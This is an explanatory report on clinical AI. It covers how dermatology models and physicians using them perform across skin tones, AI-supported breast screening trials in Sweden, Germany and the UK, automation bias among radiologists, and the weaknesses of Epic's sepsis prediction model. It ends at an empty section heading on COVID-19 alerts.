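### Skin tone in the image collections

Few training collections record skin tone, so the exact number of dark-skinned patients in most of them is unknown. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an evaluation in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. Many models depend on two sources, the HAM10000 collection of 10,015 images and the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The darker skin types, IV to VI, are scarce in both, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*.

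Datasets that report skin tone contain few cases on dark skin. The MILK10k collection sorts 5,240 lesions into six classes by skin tone. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) found only 111 lesions in the two darkest classes combined, and six in the darkest. Test data can also include few such cases. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes a system whose validation data had less than 3% type V cases and a single type VI case. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses for the diagnosis and monitoring* found that only 12 of 64 deep-learning studies on skin diseases other than cancer reported ethnicity or skin type.

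### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built the first public test set with biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Its 656 photographs came from Stanford clinics, and 208 show skin types I–II, 241 show types III–IV and 207 show types V–VI. They used the set to test three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant.

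They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5. The models had scored 0.88 to 0.94 on their original test images, but scored only 0.56 to 0.67 on the new set. These are the results by skin tone, with those for three dermatologists who judged the same photographs:

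| | Light skin, all diseases | Dark skin, all diseases | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Most of the drop from the original scores also occurred on light skin. The HAM10000 model, for example, fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on light skin and scored another 0.15 lower on dark skin. Its training images were all taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, whereas the new photographs mostly came from smartphones. The new set also included more rare diseases and more lesions that a clinician had found ambiguous enough to biopsy.

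The gap was wider in the share of cancers detected. DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, and ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. But the two groups of patients had different cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues matched patients by diagnosis where they could and otherwise by a similar type of disease, so 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common kinds, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Among common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was no lower on dark skin, while the other two models' AUCs still were. The comparisons among common diseases are imprecise because they include only 16 cancers on dark skin.

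The study doesn't report how much of the gap came from wrong labels and how much from missing images, but it has evidence on both. Many training collections use labels that dermatologists assigned from photographs. By majority vote, the three dermatologists in the study recognised 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. (Those figures are from the supplementary table. The main text gives 72% and 59%, but its p-value matches only the table's figures.) A model trained on labels like these would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign.

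Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the HAM10000 model's gap, the largest of the three, because a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in its training data. A lack of images of dark skin or of rare cancers is a likelier cause. Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm, reweighting the existing images to minimise error on its worst-performing group, as Sagawa and colleagues had done on waterbirds. The retrained model still scored 0.63 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin. However, Daneshjou and colleagues had grouped the images by source, not by skin tone.

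### Repairing the gap with new images

Further training on the new set closed the gap. The researchers trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on 60% of the photographs, roughly 390 images including about 125 of dark skin, and tested them on a held-out 20%. Over 20 random splits, DeepDerm averaged 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark. The HAM10000 model averaged 0.74 and 0.77, which was hardly any improvement on light skin but a gain of 0.20 on dark.

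The new photographs included dark skin and rare cancers, had biopsy labels, and were taken with the clinics' own cameras, so the experiment can't show which of these differences closed the gap. The test images also came from the same clinics, so the improvement might not carry over to another hospital.

A later study, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that unfamiliar diseases may be a bigger problem than unfamiliar skin tones. A model trained on skin cancers had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each category) of 0.62 on familiar types of lesion and 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions absent from its training. Random guessing among that collection's seven categories would score 0.14. Across the four models tested, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring skin-tone groups was 0.10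 to 0.18, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

These figures come from different tasks, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Chance alone would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three groups, and each group had only 55 to 77 test images. The result still matters for deciding which images to collect, because a clinic that mainly sees eczema and fungal infections may gain little from more photographs of melanoma on dark skin.

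The benefit of new data also depends on what a model has already learned. With ten labelled examples per category, a model pretrained on a wide range of dermatology images reached 0.41, while the cancer model stayed at 0.19.

### Physicians before and after an AI suggestion

Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, along with trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The study used 364 photographs of 46 diseases. Most showed one of eight conditions that look like inflammation, and about a third showed skin of types V and VI. Participants saw one photograph at a time and named up to three possible diseases. If the AI's answer differed from theirs, they could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. They then learned the correct answer, sooner than they could in a clinic.

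The researchers had trained the AI on 31,219 images chosen for diversity. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. The main analysis used the first ten answers from 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check. For the eight diseases, the share of correct answers was:

| | Leading diagnosis, alone | Leading diagnosis, with AI | Any listed diagnosis, alone | Any listed diagnosis, with AI |
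|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care physicians | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

The low scores partly reflect how hard it is to diagnose a rash from one photograph without a medical history. Having a fourth diagnosis on the list explains little of the improvement in the last column. The figures were still 59% and 46% when the AI's suggestion replaced the third diagnosis instead of being added as a fourth. Wrong suggestions displaced a correct leading diagnosis in fewer than 2% of cases.

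Some participants instead saw suggestions from a simulated future system that was right 84% of the time. With its help, primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses were four percentage points more accurate than those of unaided dermatologists. Moving the button for adopting the AI's answer as the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom cut the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians.

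### Fewer errors, unequally shared

Without AI, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, and primary-care physicians' were three points less accurate. AI help widened the gap for primary-care physicians by another five points. There was no statistically significant widening for dermatologists. The estimates imply that their gap grew by about one point for leading diagnoses and shrank by three points for the full list of possible diagnoses.

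The published figures imply that, with AI assistance, primary-care physicians' wrong leading diagnoses fell from about 86 to 75 per 100 images of light skin, and from about 89 to 83 per 100 images of dark skin. Errors fell for both groups, but the gap widened because the improvement on light skin was nearly twice as large. Since errors were so common to begin with, the share made on dark skin rose only from about 33% to 34%.

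The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so the wider gap must have come from how physicians used it, and testing the AI alone would not have revealed it. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI's answers prompted physicians to consider diseases they couldn't rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases can be ruled out on dark skin.

A second opinion might catch some of the remaining errors. Primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist, though each referral takes a specialist's time. But dermatologists recommended biopsies less often on dark skin when the disease was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can resemble a rash, and more often when it was eczema, which would mean more needless procedures.

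### Newer models and devices in use

Specialised models also perform worse on dark skin, on average. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined six studies that reported results by skin tone and found an AUC of 0.89 for lighter skin (types I–III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV–VI).

Some errors are false alarms rather than missed cancers. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) found that models trained on HAM10000 detected cancers only slightly less often on darker skin. But when one of them called a lesion malignant, it was right 90% of the time on lighter skin and 48% of the time on darker skin. Such a model would send more dark-skinned patients for needless biopsies. Part of the difference could arise without any bias in the model if a smaller share of the lesions on darker skin were cancers.

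Results for general-purpose models are mixed. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* used 324 photographs from the Stanford set. According to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, GPT-4o detected all the melanomas on skin types I–II, 29% of those on types III–IV and 43% of those on types V–VI. Judging by the confidence intervals, each group had only five to seven melanomas, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

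Frederickson and colleagues found no such decline in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. They tested it on 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups. From dermoscope images alone, its top three diagnoses included the correct one for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest. When it had to choose between benign and malignant, it was right for 63% of lesions in the darkest group and 55% in the lightest. But its overall accuracy at that choice was only 56%, and a model that guesses is equally inaccurate on every skin tone, so the lack of a decline is weak evidence that a more accurate model would also be fair.

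Some newer models come closer to specialists. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three models with dermatologists on 78 cases, about a quarter of them with skin of type V or VI. Gemini 3 Flash's leading diagnosis matched the consensus of two dermatologists in 29.1% of comparisons, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist, though the model did slightly worse on looser measures of agreement. Real consultations can be much harder than public test sets. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 49% of cases in a public collection, but for only 25% of hospital consultations when given only the photographs. Adding the referring clinician's notes raised the hospital figure to 39%.

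Consumer apps performed poorly on all skin types in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*. ChatGPT and three apps together were right in 25.0% of attempts on skin types I–II, 22.1% on types III–IV and 18.4% on types V–VI. The lightest and darkest groups differed by nine correct answers out of 136 attempts in each group, which could easily be chance.

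There is even less evidence on medical devices. *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care in 2024, it warned that data on sensitivity were limited for skin types IV–VI. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a British study of a device for remote skin-cancer assessment, included 25 patients with those skin types among 622, too few to tell whether the device misses cancer more often on dark skin than on light skin.

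Checking these systems' positive results would take many appointments. In Tjiu and Lu's pooled estimates, AI detects 91% of cancers and correctly clears 64% of benign lesions. If 50 of 1,000 lesions were cancers, such a system would flag about 45 cancers and 342 benign lesions, or seven to eight false alarms for each cancer found. Choosing which results to review by the model's stated confidence may not reduce this work safely, because Dolphin and Knowles found such ratings poorly calibrated in all three models they tested.

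### Where AI narrowed the gap

AI can make diagnosis more equal if physicians' own accuracy is unequal, as it often is. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of physicians and medical students. Accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. The certainty of this evidence is very low, and all the studies took place in North America or Europe.

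The retrained models in the Stanford study show how AI could help. They scored 0.74 and 0.77 on dark skin, against the dermatologists' 0.62, and about the same as the dermatologists on light skin. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because pooling three dermatologists' yes-or-no votes gives only four possible ratings, too few to rank lesions finely. The dermatologists also could not examine the patients.

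HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a later experiment that Xu and colleagues published in 2026. In it, 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous and 153 primary-care physicians listed possible diagnoses, with help from a model designed to be fair across skin tones. Both groups became more accurate with this help, and the disparity between skin tones shrank. Groh and colleagues' AI was also balanced across skin tones, yet primary-care physicians' accuracy gap widened when they used it. A clinic therefore can't infer an AI's effect on its patients from the AI's scores alone. It would have to record skin tone and compare its doctors' final diagnoses with and without the AI.

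## Breast cancer screening with AI in Sweden

A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the AI's risk score was used to decide how many radiologists read each examination. This triage reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists working with AI also found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Two years of follow-up showed no large increase in missed cancers.

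### From two readers to one

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases in a consensus meeting. The second reading finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,300 extra readings.

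Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a woman develops symptoms between screenings. Some grew after the last screening, but in 20–30% of cases the earlier mammogram already showed highly suspicious signs. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so programmes use their frequency to measure what screening misses.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer assigned 105,934 women, aged 40 to 80, either to standard double reading or to a new procedure. In the new procedure, Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists looked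 at the images without the marks before turning the marks on. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of women, two radiologists read the examination.

This differs from the selective review described earlier, because a radiologist still looks at every examination and makes the final decision. Lång and colleagues' results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how well the score separated high-risk from low-risk examinations:

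| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The researchers also hoped to use automation bias. They let radiologists see the score, expecting a low score to reduce false alarms and a high one to reduce missed cancers.

### What the final results established

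*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on interval cancers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
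|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common when most women's mammograms had only one reader. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, the AI procedure passed this test of non-inferiority.

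Many headlines reported instead that AI had reduced interval cancers by 12%, which the trial didn't establish. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The two groups differed by 11 interval cancers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups of this size with the same underlying risk. Detecting a true 12% fall with 80% probability would take roughly 570,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

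The press text from *The Lancet*, which ecancer reprinted as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nonetheless presented the 12% reduction as a finding. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) described the decreases as "significant". Gommers and colleagues were more careful, writing that the study was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The same caution applies to the lower number of aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, which they reported only descriptively.

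The evidence that screening with AI found more cancers is stronger. The increase was 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding breast tissue, but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

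The gain in sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number at the start. Later screenings will probably find some of the 65 cancers "missing" from the control group. Others may never have caused illness, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

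Whether AI reduced errors overall therefore depends on what counts as a miss. Interval cancers and false alarms totaled 854 with AI and 858 without, almost no change. But if the additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused harm later, errors fell.

### Where the saving came from

The number of readings in the AI group is close to the number expected from the procedure. One reading per woman gives 53,043. Second readings for the 3,800 women with a score of 10 and the 368 without a score bring the total to 57,211. The 2,023 consensus meetings, with two radiologists at each, account for nearly all the rest.

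Radiologists had worried that single reading would make them nervous and lead them to send more cases to consensus meetings, but the rate of consensus meetings hardly changed (3.8% with AI, 3.7% without). The AI replaced readings, whereas hospital alert systems can add to the work.

The trial counted readings but did not time them. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assumed, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken about 970 hours. However, high-scoring examinations may take longer than average to read, and the money saved also depends on the price of the software.

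Most of the remaining readings still find no cancer. At the same speed, a radiologist would read examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for about 100 hours for each cancer found. These readings were also the most likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed.

### Where training-data bias could remain

Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They used biopsy results to label the cancers, and they also marked visible cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. This corrects labels that would otherwise count those areas as healthy, but only for cancers that somebody eventually found.

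*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests that interval cancers remain difficult for AI to detect. On Norwegian screening data, the newer version of the model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

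Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. In women with extremely dense breasts, the AI procedure had a sensitivity of 71.1%, against 60% for double reading. Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement was consistent across density and age groups. But Hernström and colleagues reported a somewhat higher rate of false alarms in the AI group among women aged 60 and over.

Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which are abnormal cells that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. The published counts imply that screening found 68 of 75 known in-situ cancers with AI and 45 of 49 without, or about nine in ten in both groups. In-situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few are found between screenings and sensitivity has little room to rise. Screening also found 51% more in-situ cancers in the AI group, so a gap in the training data probably doesn't explain the lack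 of improvement. About half of the increase came from high-grade cancers, which are likely to become invasive, and none came from low-grade ones. The rest came from intermediate-grade cancers, which could add to overdiagnosis.

Invasive lobular cancer, a less common type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, is a more plausible weak spot for AI. Radiologists found 31 such cancers with AI and 40 without, while detection of most other types rose. The difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study that also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, but its numbers were small too, and another study did not find that AI tends to give lobular cancers low scores.

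Up to 35% of the population invited for screening had an immigrant background, so the trial probably included women from many parts of the world. But the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can calculate whether the AI worked equally well for all of them. The trial also used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single unit read all the images. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there would be no second reading to eliminate.

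### Results from Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. PRAIM covered much more varied conditions, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read each examination, but either or both could use an AI system called Vara.

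Vara labelled 57% of examinations "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The alert came after the radiologist's own judgement, so it couldn't influence the first reading.

Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. The researchers don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts were also right. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had labelled normal. Reading each of those examinations once, at the measured average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. The programme's second reading would add to that.

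Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 18%. Slightly fewer women were recalled with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Detection rose by 17% in women with non-dense breasts and 19% in those with dense breasts. It rose by 12% in women in their fifties and 23% in those in their sixties, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between the age groups.

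PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read examinations it had labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, so the group without AI contained more suspicious cases. PRAIM corrected for this imbalance by giving more weight to comparable examinations, and a check with an imaginary treatment suggested that the correction worked. But the uncorrected detection rates differed by only about 8%, so more than half of the estimated advantage depends on the correction.

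The additional cancers also differed from those in Sweden. Most of the increase was in in-situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Without data on interval cancers, it is unclear how much of this early detection helped the women.

### Results by ethnicity, and a change of machine

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did have data on ethnicity. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they tested Google's mammography AI on past examinations of 115,973 women in the United Kingdom, with 39 months of follow-up. Of all cancers, including those that appeared later, the AI identified 54% and the first human reader identified 44%.

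The study found no systematic disadvantage by ethnicity, deprivation, age or breast density. For women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference. That group had 1,132 women, perhaps 20 of whom had cancer, so even a study this large can't rule out a serious gap.

The type of machine made a clearer difference. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer, against 6.3% on the older model, which had supplied far more of the images. When the researchers ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other. Human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cancers above normal examinations as well as before, but the researchers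 had set its recall threshold using images from 2016. Resetting the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. A programme that hadn't monitored recalls would have sent many more cases to its radiologists.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. Readings before the final discussion of disputed cases fell by 46%, but readings for those discussions rose by 60%, and total reading time fell by an estimated 32%. In the simulation, the human-AI pair found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found.

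### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

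| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But as Diagnostic Imaging noted, the experiment did not include readings without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

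A smaller experiment in 2026 did include unaided readings and used a real commercial AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases, first alone and then with AI six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less closely. On normal mammograms where the AI had raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared more women with AI than alone (39% against 21%).

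### Why the experiments and the trial are compatible

The main difference between the experiment and MASAI is how often the AI was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment. In MASAI, at most about 2.5 women in 1,000 had a known cancer that the AI had scored below 10. This upper limit assumes that every interval cancer had received a low score. If 3% of the suggestions in the experiment had been wrong, and radiologists had reacted in the same way, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy would have been about 78% instead of 62%.

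False alarms were more common in MASAI. Radiologists found no cancer in 2,667 of the first 2,875 examinations with a score of 10, and they recalled only 208 of those 2,667 women. They therefore cleared 92% of these apparent false alarms, though a few of the women may have developed an interval cancer later. It probably helped that the radiologists knew most high-scoring examinations are normal. In other tasks, people can catch a quite different share of the AI's errors.

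Dratsch and colleagues also used a simulated AI. Planted errors can affect mammograms that both a real system and an unaided radiologist would assess correctly. Chen's team used real AI errors, but selected so many that the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Both experiments measure what happens after the AI makes an error. A screening programme also benefits when the AI is right, and MASAI's results include the effects of both correct and incorrect AI assessments.

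Total misses can fall even if radiologists become worse at correcting the AI's misses. Suppose an AI misses 15 of every 100 cancers that a radiologist could see, close to the share of cancers found in MASAI with scores below 10. If automation bias lowers radiologists' sensitivity on those 15 by 32 percentage points, as in Chen's experiment, they find about five fewer cancers. A rise of about six points in their sensitivity on the other 85 would offset this, and a larger rise would reduce total misses. Women whose cancers the AI fails to recognise would still be worse off, particularly in MASAI's procedure, where most of them have only one reader, who already knows that the score is low.

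This balance may change as radiologists get used to the system. The increase in cancers found was 20% among MASAI's first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect growing experience and trust in the AI. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead to over-reliance. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A region could watch for over-reliance by having a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring examinations without seeing the score. The sample would have to be very large, because only about one cancer is found in every 5,000 examinations scored 1 to 7.

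## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis alerts give nurses and doctors more checks to do, whereas AI in Swedish breast screening reduced the number of readings radiologists did. Most checks prompted by the alerts find no sepsis. The first version of the most widely used system did badly in independent tests. The revised version ranks patients much better but still gives several false alarms for each true one.

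Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and fluids help most when they start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as a fast pulse have many other causes, so doctors often can't be sure until later. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

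### How doctors' suspicions got into the model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Its developers fitted the weights to data from about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. The software recalculates the score several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

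Epic labelled a patient in the training data as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing habits vary between hospitals, and a case that no doctor recognised would be labelled "no sepsis", which would bias the labels towards undercounting sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan evaluation, explained in the University of Michigan article that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the cases doctors noticed, when they noticed them, even though doctors are known to miss some.

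The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:20 the software recalculates the score, the order pushes it over the threshold, and an alert appears. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00, the model is counted as having predicted it 40 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected it before the alert.

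Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this problem label leakage. The doctor's order is a kind of shortcut for the model, but it is absent for the patients an alert is supposed to help, because their doctors don't yet suspect sepsis.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

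Michigan's threshold was a score of 6. Scores reached it in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged the other 843, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the number as 15 when each patient can trigger only one alert. If staff re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations to find one case.

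About 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Most of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged were also already getting timely treatment, and only 183 were not. These figures imply that roughly 870 patients with sepsis did not get timely antibiotics, and that the model flagged 21% of them. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, so it was hardly better than chance at identifying the patients whose treatment was late.

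Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic is right that thresholds involve a trade-off, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the company's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6.

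### Predictions made before anyone had acted

Kamran and colleagues tested the same model on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They first counted every prediction up to discharge, then removed those made after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they removed those made after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria.

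| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is no better than guessing, so the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. In the same article, an Epic spokesperson responded that some organisations had reported better patient outcomes with the same model in other workflows.

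Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions also use less information. A simple comparison model that used no doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half as far. The scoring method may have contributed too. The researchers judged each stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances of a high score.

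*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also found that the model gave little warning in two Houston emergency departments. It flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

### Alerts during COVID-19

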